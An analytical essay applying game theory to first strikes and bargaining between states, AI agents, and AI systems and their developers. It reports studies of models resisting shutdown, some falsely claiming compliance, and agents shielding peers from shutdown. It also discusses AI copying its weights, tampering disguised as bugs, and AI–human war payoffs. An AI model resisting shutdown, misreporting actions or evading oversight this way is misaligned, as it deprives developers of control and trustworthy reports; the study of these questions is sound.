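Contests between AI agents are a more direct test. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 such contests, in which defending agents patched 54.3 per cent of the flaws and attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3 per cent of cases. But when a defence counted as successful only if it kept the service running and stopped every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Other researchers expect AI agents to help attackers more than defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) gives as one reason that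 tools for finding flaws don't predict how an attack will unfold.

The balance between offence and defence depends heavily on who has AI tools. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns of countries whose enemies attack with frontier models while their own defenders can't get them because of price or another state's export controls. In a model from *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), successful attacks rise disproportionately when AI makes attackers four times as fast but doesn't speed up defenders.

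A software attack is therefore far from certain to succeed between governments with similar models, or between similar AI agents, but it is more promising against anyone with older tools. Developers can nearly always stop a system that runs only on their own machines. The system's chances against them depend on how well it can get past the people and models guarding the network.

Zero-days give attackers one reason to move early, because a flaw can't be exploited once the defender has patched it. But striking first with a zero-day rarely leaves the other side unable to respond.

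### What survives to hit back

A nuclear strike can destroy a country without disarming it. A strike that flattens every city can still fail to prevent retaliation if one missile submarine remains at sea. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack a second-strike capability.

Ou's model uses one probability for both destroying and disarming. To separate them, let *d* be the probability that the other side's weapons destroy a party if they are fired, and *e* the probability that a first strike leaves the other side unable to fire. As before, *r* is the probability that the other side will attack. A party that waits is destroyed with probability *rd*, and a party that attacks is destroyed with probability (1 − *e*)*d*. Attacking is safer only when

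*r* > 1 − *e*

The destructive power *d* cancels out, so the strike threshold depends on the chance of disarming the enemy. That chance falls quickly as the number of targets grows. If an attack destroys each hidden launcher with probability 0.95, it destroys all of them with probability 0.60 if there are ten and 0.08 if there are fifty. The threshold is therefore 0.40 against ten launchers and 0.92 against fifty. A civilization with settlements around fifty stars would have similar protection.

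This assumes that each launcher's chance of surviving doesn't depend on whether the others survive. But a new way to track submarines, such as the AI-assisted search that Rendall and colleagues mention, could expose the whole fleet at once.

The threat of retaliation can also bring an attack forward instead of preventing it. The Modern War Institute points out that once a rival has tested a nuclear weapon, a failed strike risks a nuclear reply. A government determined to strike must therefore act earlier, when the evidence is poorer, and may end up attacking a peaceful energy programme.

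Copies give an AI system a weaker kind of protection. If it has copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to other data centres, developers who want to shut it down have to find every copy. But to retaliate, a copy on a disk needs chips, electricity and a way to affect the world, and people can cut these off without knowing where every copy is.

Backups kept by humans make attacks by either side less final. They limit the damage a hostile system can do, and they let developers restore a system they have switched off. If a developer reliably keeps the weights of retired models, a system that cares about its own survival has less reason to resist shutdown, much as the shelters in the stag hunt made waiting less dangerous.

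A first strike between AI agents is the least likely to be final. An agent that crashes a competitor gains a few minutes before the owner restarts the competitor, and the owner may have a log showing who attacked.

### Who did it?

A victim can retaliate only if it knows whom to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several potential attackers and a defender with imperfect evidence. The defender may detect an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or blame the wrong party. Iran failed to detect Stuxnet for more than a year and blamed its broken centrifuges on faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage. When teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into American military computers in 1998, American investigators first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to come from.

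In the model, an attacker strikes when its gain exceeds the added risk of punishment, and the defender punishes a suspect when it is sure enough of that suspect's guilt. Suppose A and B attack equally often and the evidence can't tell them apart. After an attack, the defender thinks each is 50 per cent likely to be guilty. If A starts attacking three times as often, the defender thinks A is 75 per cent likely to be guilty and B 25 per cent. B now runs less risk of punishment, so it attacks more often too, as would any other potential attacker. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence exploited North Korea's reputation in this way when it used North Korean internet addresses to attack the 2018 Winter Olympics.

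Aggression spreads in this model, as it does in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, but the spread has a limit, and there is only one equilibrium. Suspicion depends on how often each party attacks compared with the others, so if A and B both double their attacks, neither becomes less suspect.

Better forensics can weaken deterrence. Suppose the evidence after an attack makes A 75 per cent likely to be guilty and B 25 per cent, and the defender punishes anyone who is at least 70 per cent likely to be guilty. A is then punished for every attack that leaves such evidence. If a new test proves A's guilt in half of these attacks, the probability that A is guilty falls to 60 per cent in the unproven cases, so A escapes punishment half the time. A defender that can commit itself in advance does better. According to Baliga and colleagues, it may do best to retaliate less after very ambiguous attacks,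 and to get tougher with the adversaries that are easiest to deter rather than the most aggressive ones.

Attackers can hide their role like this in several kinds of AI conflict. A government can disguise sabotage of a rival's AI project as a software fault. Agents that can easily open new accounts can attack under many names. If an AI system tampered with its developers' research, they might blame a bug, as Iran blamed its engineers. Developers who switch off their own system can't hide their role, because hardly anyone else could have done it.

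In Liu's universe the victim is dead, so anonymity matters only if somebody else is watching.

### Witnesses

Dam asks what an agent should do when it has located one neighbour but can't be sure there are no others. The agent wants to survive as long as possible, and it can strike the neighbour, collaborate with it or do neither.

In the main example, striking looks like an easy choice. The neighbour is a known aggressor that will attack at every step after the first, and each attack kills with probability 0.99. The agent's own strike works with probability 0.9. Even when nobody attacks, the agent dies with probability 0.1 at each step. Over three steps, it is alive, on average, at the start of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, a gain of 0.722 steps from striking, provided that nobody else acts.

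Now suppose an unseen party would destroy the aggressor before it attacks, help the agent if it has held its fire, and attack the agent if it has struck. Doing nothing could then be better by almost 0.9 steps. If the agent gives this possibility probability *w*, striking remains the better choice as long as

(1 − *w*) × 0.722 ≥ *w* × 0.9

This holds when *w* is at most 0.445. Up to that point, striking is better whatever the agent believes unseen parties would do. Above it, some beliefs favour striking and others don't. The limit depends on how far ahead the agent looks and on whether unseen parties might help it:

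| Later steps | Unseen parties may help or harm | They never help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

Over the longest horizon of two hundred steps, striking adds only about seven steps to the agent's expected life, because the agent will probably die of something else before long. A powerful enough helper could keep it alive for nearly all two hundred. If no such help is possible, the limit hardly changes with the horizon. The limit also depends on distance. Over six later steps, it rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no unseen party's reply can arrive before the fifth step.

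These limits don't show that striking is wrong. The belief that produces the lowest ones is peculiar, since it involves an invisible guardian who rewards patience and punishes violence. An agent with evidence about its surroundings might reasonably dismiss it. And if the agent assumes nothing about unseen parties, the limit is below one half for every course, including peaceful ones. Dam's result counts against any argument, for shooting or for holding fire, that considers only the two parties who have met. (It doesn't apply to an agent that knows every alternative would destroy it.)

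Witnesses can make it worthwhile to attack a harmless neighbour. In another of Dam's examples, striking the neighbour reveals the agent to a weak enemy, which attacks it at once. A strong enemy with a single shot then thinks the agent is less likely to still be there when the shot arrives, so it fires at someone else. On average, the agent is alive at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing.

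Earlier writers thought that possible witnesses were a reason for restraint. Dam describes a formula from Korhonen (2013), in which an attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies its target, hits it, destroys it and provokes no reply from anyone it has overlooked. If it is 95 per cent sure of each condition, it still faces a 19 per cent chance of punishment. Yu (2015) agreed with Liu that a civilization should hide, but concluded that it should leave its neighbours alone.

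Jebari and Asker suggest that some mechanism keeps a large unseen population from attacking. Two civilizations that both accept this can avoid the Hobbesian trap. But the mechanism could simply be concealment. If nobody has attacked Earth because nobody has noticed it, contact would end that protection. The argument would be much stronger if Earth's neighbours had known about it for a long time.

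Governments know nearly all the other players. A state that attacks a rival's data centres knows which allies and neutral powers will be watching and can estimate what they will do. AI agents on an open network are closer to Dam's situation, because any of them may have an unseen owner, monitor or ally. An AI system that plans to act against its developers has the same problem. If it can't tell a test from the real thing, it has to allow for the possibility of a witness whenever it acts.

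### When someone else might shoot

The presence of many parties can also reduce the number of strikes, because each hopes that another will strike instead. According to *Counterterrorism*, a game-theoretic analysis, governments attack terrorists too little because the attacks benefit every potential target, and they take too many defensive measures because these mostly protect the country that takes them.

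*The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes* (Konrad, 2024) shows that the order in which the threatened parties act can determine the outcome. For example, three towns, one rich, one middling and one poor, might face three raiders, each of whom will rob the richest town not yet robbed. Each town can eliminate one raider, and would lose less by doing so than by being raided.

If the poor town chooses first, it eliminates a raider to protect itself, since the other two will rob the richer towns. The middling town then does the same, followed by the rich one, and no raids happen. If the rich town chooses first, it does nothing, because some raider would rob it anyway. The middling town does nothing for the same reason. Only the poor town eliminates a raider, and the other two raids go ahead. With a fourth raider, no town can save itself by eliminating just one, so none of them acts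 in either order.

Liu's hunters would have a similar reason to wait. Navarro and Pereau (2026), whose work Dam summarizes, treat the decision to destroy a newly revealed planet as a volunteer's dilemma, in which every hunter wants the planet gone but would rather let another fire. If a hunter loses a tenth as much by firing as it gains from the planet's destruction, the chance that nobody fires is 1 per cent with two hunters and approaches 10 per cent as their number grows. Exposure is still very dangerous, but slightly less so when there are more hunters.

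Free-riding could matter a lot if a dangerous AI agent were spreading across many countries' networks. A government that shut it down would protect the others too, but would bear the expense and perhaps the retaliation alone. Each government would have a reason to harden its own systems and wait for another to act, so the agent might survive because too few were willing to strike.

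## Survival, scarce resources and the option of a bargain

Liu's two axioms are that a civilization needs survival above all, and that it keeps growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays fixed. These axioms support attack less strongly than they seem to, because a party that cares about survival and resources can lose both in a war.

### Survival above everything

Liu's argument needs the survival axiom to mean that survival outranks everything else, so that a civilization always takes the course with the lowest chance of extinction. Such a civilization would wipe out a thousand inhabited worlds to cut its own risk of extinction by one in a billion. The axiom could instead make the weaker claim that a civilization has to exist before it can pursue anything else. That is true of nearly any party with goals, but it lets a civilization risk its survival for other things, as people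 do when they drive to see a friend.

The stronger claim, that survival outranks everything, helps to explain how a civilization without malice could kill, because it makes conscience irrelevant. A guilty conscience and lost trade both add to what an attacker loses by striking. If strikes succeed seven times in ten, the strike threshold in Ou's formula is 0.44 when that loss is a tenth as bad as extinction, 0.31 when it is a hundredth as bad, and 0.30 when survival outranks everything. The threshold falls no further than 0.30 because a failed strike can also get the attacker killed.

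### A finite stock of matter

The scarcity axiom is right about the long run, because steady growth exhausts any fixed stock. A civilization that now uses the resources of one star, and whose use grows by 1 per cent a year, would need those of a hundred billion stars, roughly a galaxy's worth, in about 2,500 years. Light takes around 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so limits on travel would slow growth long before the matter ran out. Civilizations close to each other could still want the same stars much earlier.

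Scarcity makes those neighbours rivals, but that doesn't mean either should exterminate the other. Two farmers who share a small river are also rivals, and they can divide the water or trade it. Killing a rival is one way to get a larger share, but it often wastes resources. In *Death's End*, the weapon that destroys the solar system flattens it into two dimensions, including all the matter that is supposed to be scarce. Such a strike might make sense as self-defence, but it doesn't gain the attacker any resources.

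In *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) objects that the axioms need the further assumption that civilizations are naturally hidden from each other. He argues that space is fairly transparent, since a good telescope could pick out huge structures or machines that give off a lot of energy, and probes could look more closely. If the most advanced civilizations killed everyone they could see, they would have checked every star by now and destroyed Earth. And if they all avoid building anything visible, Smith argues, none are left to do the exterminating.

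The best reply is that a hunter doesn't need to build anything large. In the novels, one small projectile moving at close to the speed of light can destroy a star. Earth's survival is also weaker evidence than it looks. People have been sending out radio signals for little more than a century, so a civilization more than about sixty light-years away hasn't had time to detect them and strike Earth.

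That reply leaves a gap, though. Oxygen in the atmosphere has made life on Earth detectable for around two billion years. If strikes are nearly free and survival outranks everything, hunters shouldn't wait for radio signals. They should sterilize every living planet they can see, since any of them might produce a rival, and nobody has sterilized this one. (People could only ever ask the question on a planet that survived, so it is hard to know how much weight this deserves.)

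### Fearon's bargaining range

War uses up some of what the two sides are fighting over, so whatever the outcome, both would have done better to agree to it beforehand without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that anyone explaining a war between rational parties therefore has to show what kept them from reaching such an agreement, not just that each had something to gain by fighting.

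In Fearon's model, A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. Fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both sides prefer a peaceful division to war if A's share *x* satisfies

*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*

Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war that would do 0.1 of damage to each side. War is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both would do better with any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of this range equals the total damage, 0.2, regardless of who is stronger. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range moves up to between 0.8 and 1. Being stronger therefore lets a party demand a better deal, but doesn't by itself give it a reason to fight.

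The survival axiom makes the bargaining range wider. The figures above assume that each side values a share in proportion to its size. A party that mainly wants to stay alive values the part it needs for that much more than the rest, so a war that could leave it with nothing is a bad gamble. If each side valued a share by its square root, half of the matter would be worth 71 per cent as much as all of it, and the range would run from 0.25 to 0.91.

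### What can close the range

Private information can prevent a deal. Suppose B believes its own chance of winning is 0.7, while A still believes B's chance is 0.4. B now insists on at least 0.6 and A on at least 0.5, so no division satisfies both. Mild optimism doesn't rule out a deal, which becomes impossible only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.2. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so neither can simply take the other's word.

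A commitment problem arises when there is a deal both sides prefer to war, but at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. A large advantage from moving first creates this problem. Suppose the prize is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. Attacking first is then worth 0.65 to A and 0.45 to B. These add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole prize, so under any division at least one side would do better by attacking. In general, the bargaining range disappears when the advantage of moving first (here 0.3) is greater than the combined costs of war (0.2). An expected shift in power can also make promises worthless.

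Finally, the two sides may be fighting over something they can't divide. In the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War, for example, only one prince could take the Spanish throne. Fearon thinks this is rarely the real obstacle, because governments can usually bring other issues into the deal or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Alaska from Russia. Lotteries are another option, and Mafia families have apparently used them to share out construction contracts.

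None of these obstacles follows from Liu's axioms unless matter is extremely scarce. The five starships in the novel had only enough fuel between them for one or two ships, so no division could save every crew. The crews could have drawn lots, but the losers would still have had working weapons and no reason to honour the result.

Ou's extra conditions make bargaining much harder than the axioms do. Nobody can verify what a neighbour says about its strength, and no authority can enforce an agreement. If whoever shoots first wins nine times in ten, the first mover's chance of winning is 0.8 higher than the second mover's, and a deal is possible only if the two sides' combined losses from war would exceed 80 per cent of the value of what they are fighting over. Even making an offer is dangerous, because it reveals the sender's location to the other side.

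Luo Ji still makes a bargain by threatening to broadcast the location of the invading aliens' home. The aliens give up the invasion and share their technology. The two sides already know each other's location and can talk, and each can bring about the other's destruction.

### Do AI systems put survival first?

An AI system could resist shutdown even without a survival instinct, because a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. Staying on is therefore useful for almost any goal.

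In *SURVAIVAL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often current models act this way. They gave 15 models tools and put them in 142 scenarios where a simulated person left them a decision about themselves, such as whether to accept a shutdown or hand work to a replacement. The models acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26.4 per cent of episodes, with rates ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 43 per cent of the self-preservation cases, the model appeared to comply in conversation but never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken.

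Models blocked the outcome in 24 per cent of episodes when they faced deletion, but in only 12 per cent when they faced restriction. Yet they often gave their task, rather than their own fate, as the reason, and four other changes to the scenarios made that kind of resistance less common. Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation by what a model does and make no claim about its intentions.

Models also show resistance in other tests, but at very different rates. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models in 2025, and some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of trials despite explicit instructions not to. Unclear instructions may explain part of this behaviour, since Zhang and colleagues report that stronger instructions to allow shutdown reduced sabotage in most models, though they did not end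 it. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini and colleagues had models judge the same software upgrade from both sides. They inferred bias if a model invented switching costs when it was the system due for replacement but dismissed the same costs when it was the replacement.

These results don't fit the strong version of the survival axiom. A system that put survival above everything else would not comply in most episodes, unless it was complying to avoid something worse later. The motive for resisting also affects whether a bargain is possible. A system that resists only because it wants its task finished might accept a shutdown if a successor will finish it, and developers could easily agree to that. If a system valued its own existence above everything else, developers could offer it nothing in return for a permanent shutdown.

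### Trade with a system that could attack

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model a conflict between people and AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. In their model, the systems are roughly as capable as people, can plan around people's reactions, and are treated by the law as property. An owner whose system shares 40 per cent of his goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, and the police and courts would support his decision to replace it. The system can expect this, so it has a reason to disable everyone who might enforce the decision.

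Each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack by humans includes shutdown and retraining. The human payoff stands first:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A side that attacks gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if its opponent is passive, and 1,000 instead of 0 if its opponent attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would give each of them 3,000. Threats of punishment don't help, since the system already expects its owner to shut it down. In Fearon's terms this is a commitment problem, because neither side can credibly promise to keep the peace.

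However, Salib and Goldstein assume these payoffs. They accept that the situation could instead be a stag hunt or a game of chicken, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

They doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. Such a right makes the AI better off by making people worse off, so people would be tempted to repeal it. It also works only for some payoffs. The AI will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting back, and people will prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they get more than 3,000. Together they need more than 4,000, so there is enough for both if a one-sided attack yields 5,000, but not if it yields 3,999.

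Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. A system might design a vaccine in return for computing power, and both sides would gain. Courts can enforce small bargains like this, but they couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because after a breach there might be no court left. In their model, each side gains 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges it has 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a one-sided attack.

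This calculation gives gains in the distant future the same weight as gains today. If later gains are discounted, more trade can make up for it only when the parties are patient enough, though Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed. An endless series of exchanges is worth 6,000 if each counts for 0.05 per cent less than the one before, but only 3,000 if each counts for 0.1 per cent less. In the second case, no amount of trade can match the gain from an attack. With one exchange a day, the break-even point is a discount of about 20 per cent a year, including any discount for the chance that the relationship will end.

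Trade also doesn't remove the equilibrium in which both sides attack. As Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, it turns the game into a stag hunt. The strike threshold then depends on how much future trade is worth:

| Value of future trade to each side | Chance of being attacked above which it is better to attack |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

When trade is worth barely more than an attack, a one-in-a-thousand suspicion is enough to start a war. Peace becomes risk-dominant only when trade is worth more than 6,000. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more than that, but this depends on whether people still have anything to sell.

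Salib and Goldstein argue that people could have something to offer even to a system that is better at everything. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour saves money by paying an accountant $300, because she would otherwise give up $500 in billing. An AI short of chips might likewise pay people to look after its servers. An AI short of energy would have much less reason to, since people use energy too, and it might gain more by taking their supply. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, because each of these could upset the balance that makes trade attractive.

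### Bargaining during a war

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to the same kind of AI and concludes that deals would be unusually difficult. Benchmark scores don't show how likely an AI is to win a war, and there have been no earlier wars between people and machines to learn from. Some people may assume that AI systems will never be more than docile tools, and so feel certain of winning. If war would cost each side 0.1 of the value at stake, those people would demand at least 0.9, leaving the AI at most 0.1. An AI that put its chances of winning above 0.2 would expect more than that from war, even after its costs, and would refuse. Fast-growing AI capabilities would also make any promise harder to trust.

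Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit once it began. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back from total war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. This is another stag hunt. Each side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same, so a small change in what either side expects could decide the outcome.

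Human enemies often coordinate on obvious limits, such as a river, a border or a ban on gas. Schelling called these focal points and thought they worked best when both sides could cross the same line and had something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for the safety of their own, and the systems' data centres may be inside human cities.

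Goldstein suggests better measurement of what AI systems can do, caps on the growth of their capabilities, and "price lists" that match each human city with a computing cluster. The price lists are adapted from a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard. Another suggestion is to give AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica. That would give them something to lose, but they could also arm there with less human supervision.

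### Stronger AI and more players

A far stronger AI might have no need to bargain. Suppose it has a 99 per cent chance of winning, and the fighting itself would cause each side losses worth only 0.1 per cent of what is at stake. Both sides would still prefer some divisions to war, but these leave people with between 0.9 and 1.1 per cent of what is at stake, which might not be enough to live on. Goldstein leaves such systems out of his analysis and compares them to people stepping on anthills. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would make no difference to an AI that could win with trivial losses. Bargaining can help only while neither side is confident of an easy victory, and that period may be short if AI keeps improving quickly.

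Both models also have just two players. This matters because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, an owner who shuts a system down gets the benefit of a better replacement, while everybody shares the danger that the old system will retaliate. "Humanity" might therefore attack even if most people would rather trade. Fearon sets aside a similar problem with states, whose leaders can enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer most of the losses.

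Goldstein replies that AI systems could fight without having a government, whether as a group of identical copies, a corporation or rebels in a weak state. He thinks the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the players. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that war is impossible, but it doesn't show that the parties could make a binding bargain. A deal with one developer doesn't bind the next, nor does one system's promise bind another system with different goals.

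Divisions among AI systems could also help people, since some systems might prefer trading with people to joining a war against them. There is a little evidence that AI systems might side with each other instead. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Potter and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents protected other agents they had been told to shut down. It is unclear whether they would do the same for a system competing with them for chips.

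## Sudden jumps in capability and preventive attack

Fearon's bargains assume that each side's strength stays roughly the same. Liu drops that assumption with the technological explosion, which Luo Ji needs because the chain of suspicion alone gives a strong civilization little reason to attack a weak one. A civilization that can destroy stars could ignore a planet whose inhabitants have just discovered radio, since their intentions hardly matter if they can't hurt anyone.

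Luo Ji replies with human history. People hunted and gathered for well over a hundred thousand years and farmed for several thousand more, but went from the first factories to the atomic bomb in only about two hundred years. A message between distant stars can take longer than that to arrive. A planet that looks harmless through a telescope may therefore already be dangerous, and may be ahead of its observer by the time a reply arrives. Being friendly today doesn't make it safe either, because its friendly inhabitants will be long dead when their descendants have the weapons.

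The invading aliens act on this reasoning in the first novel of the trilogy. They are far ahead of humanity but expect human science to overtake them during their fleet's four-century voyage. So they send ahead subatomic computers that spoil the results of particle accelerators and halt progress in basic physics.

Liu's premise also gives whichever civilization is ahead a reason to strike while it still can, even if it has only just overtaken its neighbour, because it could be overtaken in turn.

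### Why a rising party's promise fails

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) studied a similar problem between states. Two sides divide a prize in every period, and either can fight to take all of it for good. The side that is growing stronger would like to avoid a fight by promising the other a generous share. But it would have to hand over much of that share in later periods, when it will be strong enough to refuse.

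Suppose the prize is worth 1 per period and a payoff one period away counts for 0.9 of the same payoff now, so the whole stream is worth 10. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.5. If the declining side has a 0.7 chance of winning today, its expected payoff from fighting is 0.7 × 10 − 0.5, or 6.5.

Now let that chance fall to 0.2 in the next period and stay there. The rising side could then get 0.8 × 10 − 0.5, or 7.5, by fighting, so it will never accept less. It can credibly promise to leave its neighbour only the other 2.5. Even if it also hands over the whole of today's prize, peace is worth just

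1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25

to the declining side, which therefore attacks. The result depends on how far its chance of winning will fall:

| Chance of winning from the next period on | Most that peace can offer | Better choice for the declining side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.25 | attack |
| 0.50 | 5.95 | attack |
| 0.60 | 6.85 | peace |
| 0.68 | 7.57 | peace |

The break-even point is 0.56. These offers assume the rising side will be as generous as it can credibly be. If it later left its neighbour only what the neighbour could get by fighting, peace would be worth 2.35 in the top row and 6.67 in the bottom one. The choices in those rows would not change, but the break-even point would rise to 0.66 and the third row would also end in an attack.

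The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the fall from 0.7 to 0.2 takes ten equal steps, one per period, the rising side can credibly offer a deal worth 7.05 to the declining side. The declining side takes the whole prize for five periods, then a share that shrinks from 95 to 75 per cent over the next five, and 25 per cent from then on. Neither side ever gains by breaking the deal. A deal of this kind is possible only if the fall takes at least eight equal steps.

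Powell also gives a rule for very patient states. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, and the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall by *Δ* and then stay put, it fights when

*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*

When war destroys 1 per cent of the prize, a shift of just over one percentage point is enough. When it destroys 20 per cent, the shift has to exceed 25 points, and when it destroys half, no shift is large enough. The weapons in *Death's End* are close to the first case, because they take little effort to use and the target cannot answer them. A nuclear war would destroy close to half the prize, or more.

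Powell's rising state takes a bigger share of the prize but, unlike Luo Ji's, doesn't exterminate anyone. A declining civilization that cared only about survival would rather live on a quarter of the matter for ever than fight a war with a 30 per cent chance of extinction. So a jump in a neighbour's power leads to Liu's conclusion only if the neighbour would probably kill once it could.

### War without suspicion

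In Powell's model, both sides know each other's strength and aims exactly, and they still fight. A technological explosion can therefore cause an attack without a chain of suspicion. Better information can also make war more likely. In 1938 the senior British diplomat Alexander Cadogan could still believe that Hitler might stop at Austria and the Sudetenland. By August 1939 the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, had a clearer view of Hitler's aims in the east and wrote that he could see no way of accommodating him.

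A concession can also cause the shift. Handing over a mountain pass may change who would win the next war, so a state that would otherwise give up the land may fight because of what its neighbour could demand afterwards. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips are a plausible modern case, since a government might accept losing some sales or market share to a rival but refuse to sell the hardware that would let the rival overtake it.

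Powell describes another motive, the expense of deterring an enemy for ever, which requires no shift in power. President Eisenhower did not doubt that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that this burden, if it never ended, "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". A government that has to match every advance in a rival's AI programme could come to a similar view of its own spending.

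### Programmes that a rival can't see

Large, rapid shifts in power between states are uncommon. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, introduces work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who think the dangerous shifts come mostly from decisions to build new weapons rather than from economic growth. A state that can see its rival making such a decision can deter the rival by threatening to attack. The danger comes when the rival might build in secret and reveal the weapons only once they are finished. The other state may then attack on suspicion, and sometimes the target will have been building nothing, as when the United States attacked Iraq in 2003.

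In the earlier example, even a small suspicion can justify an attack. Suppose the declining side currently gets 70 per cent of the prize, which would be worth 7 if nothing changed. Fighting now is worth 6.5. If a secret programme is about to cut the declining side's chance of winning to 0.2, peace is worth at most 3.25. That side should attack once it thinks the programme is more than 13 per cent likely to exist.

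Suspicion matters again here, but the frightened state is now suspicious about what is in the other side's laboratories, and it may not care what the other side thinks of it. Inspectors can sometimes find out what the laboratories contain.

Writers on AI disagree about whether a faster race would reduce the uncertainty or make it worse. In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies in a long "pre-AGI zone" when governments can't tell how close their rivals are, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies in the same volume that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. The volume's editors ask whether competitive pressure would also make openness less likely. Powell's model gives another reason to worry about Kreps's proposal, since a rapid shift in power is what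 makes promises worthless. Kreps's argument is stronger if the shift will come anyway and the only choice is how many years of uncertainty come before it.

### Preventive attack in the AI race

In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre told a US Senate committee that AGI might produce "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" and give a large advantage to whoever moved first (The Washington Times, 2025).

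In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study for RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether this prospect could start a war. They work through three scenarios and conclude that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

One possible reason comes from Powell's model. Suppose two states each have a 0.5 chance of winning a war, with the same costs as before. Suppose also that the first to get AGI has a 0.9 chance of winning until the other catches up, when both chances return to 0.5.

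- Before anyone has AGI, a state that expects its rival to get it can fight for a payoff of 4.5. It does better to attack if it thinks the rival is more than 40 per cent likely to succeed in the next period.
- After one state has AGI, it can fight for a payoff of 8.5. It does better to attack if it thinks the rival is more than 29 per cent likely to catch up in the next period.

The owner of an AGI monopoly needs less certainty to attack and has better evidence, since it knows that AGI is possible. The strong civilization in Kuusela and Roy's simulation behaved similarly, attacking mainly when it was fairly sure of being overtaken.

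The same model suggests why war is unlikely overall. If war would cause each side losses worth more than about 18 per cent of the value of the whole stream, neither state attacks, even when its rival is certain to succeed. War between nuclear powers could easily cause greater losses than that.

In his chapter in the Perry World House volume, James Fearon also challenges the size of the shift, arguing that countermeasures could defeat a disarming strike. Nobody can rehearse such a strike in reality, so the plan would have to work the first time. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, AGI might change who leads the world economy but would affect the outcome of a war for survival much less.

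In another chapter, Karl Mueller answers that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that fears a disarming strike may attack even if such a strike is not technically feasible.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents preventive attack as a possible source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, threatens everyone else because it may lose control of the system or use it to dominate its rivals. Either prospect gives the rivals a reason to sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on data centres.

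*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would sabotage any government's bid for dominance through AI and that, knowing this, no government would dare to try. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep the arrangement stable, the paper recommends that governments agree on ladders of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

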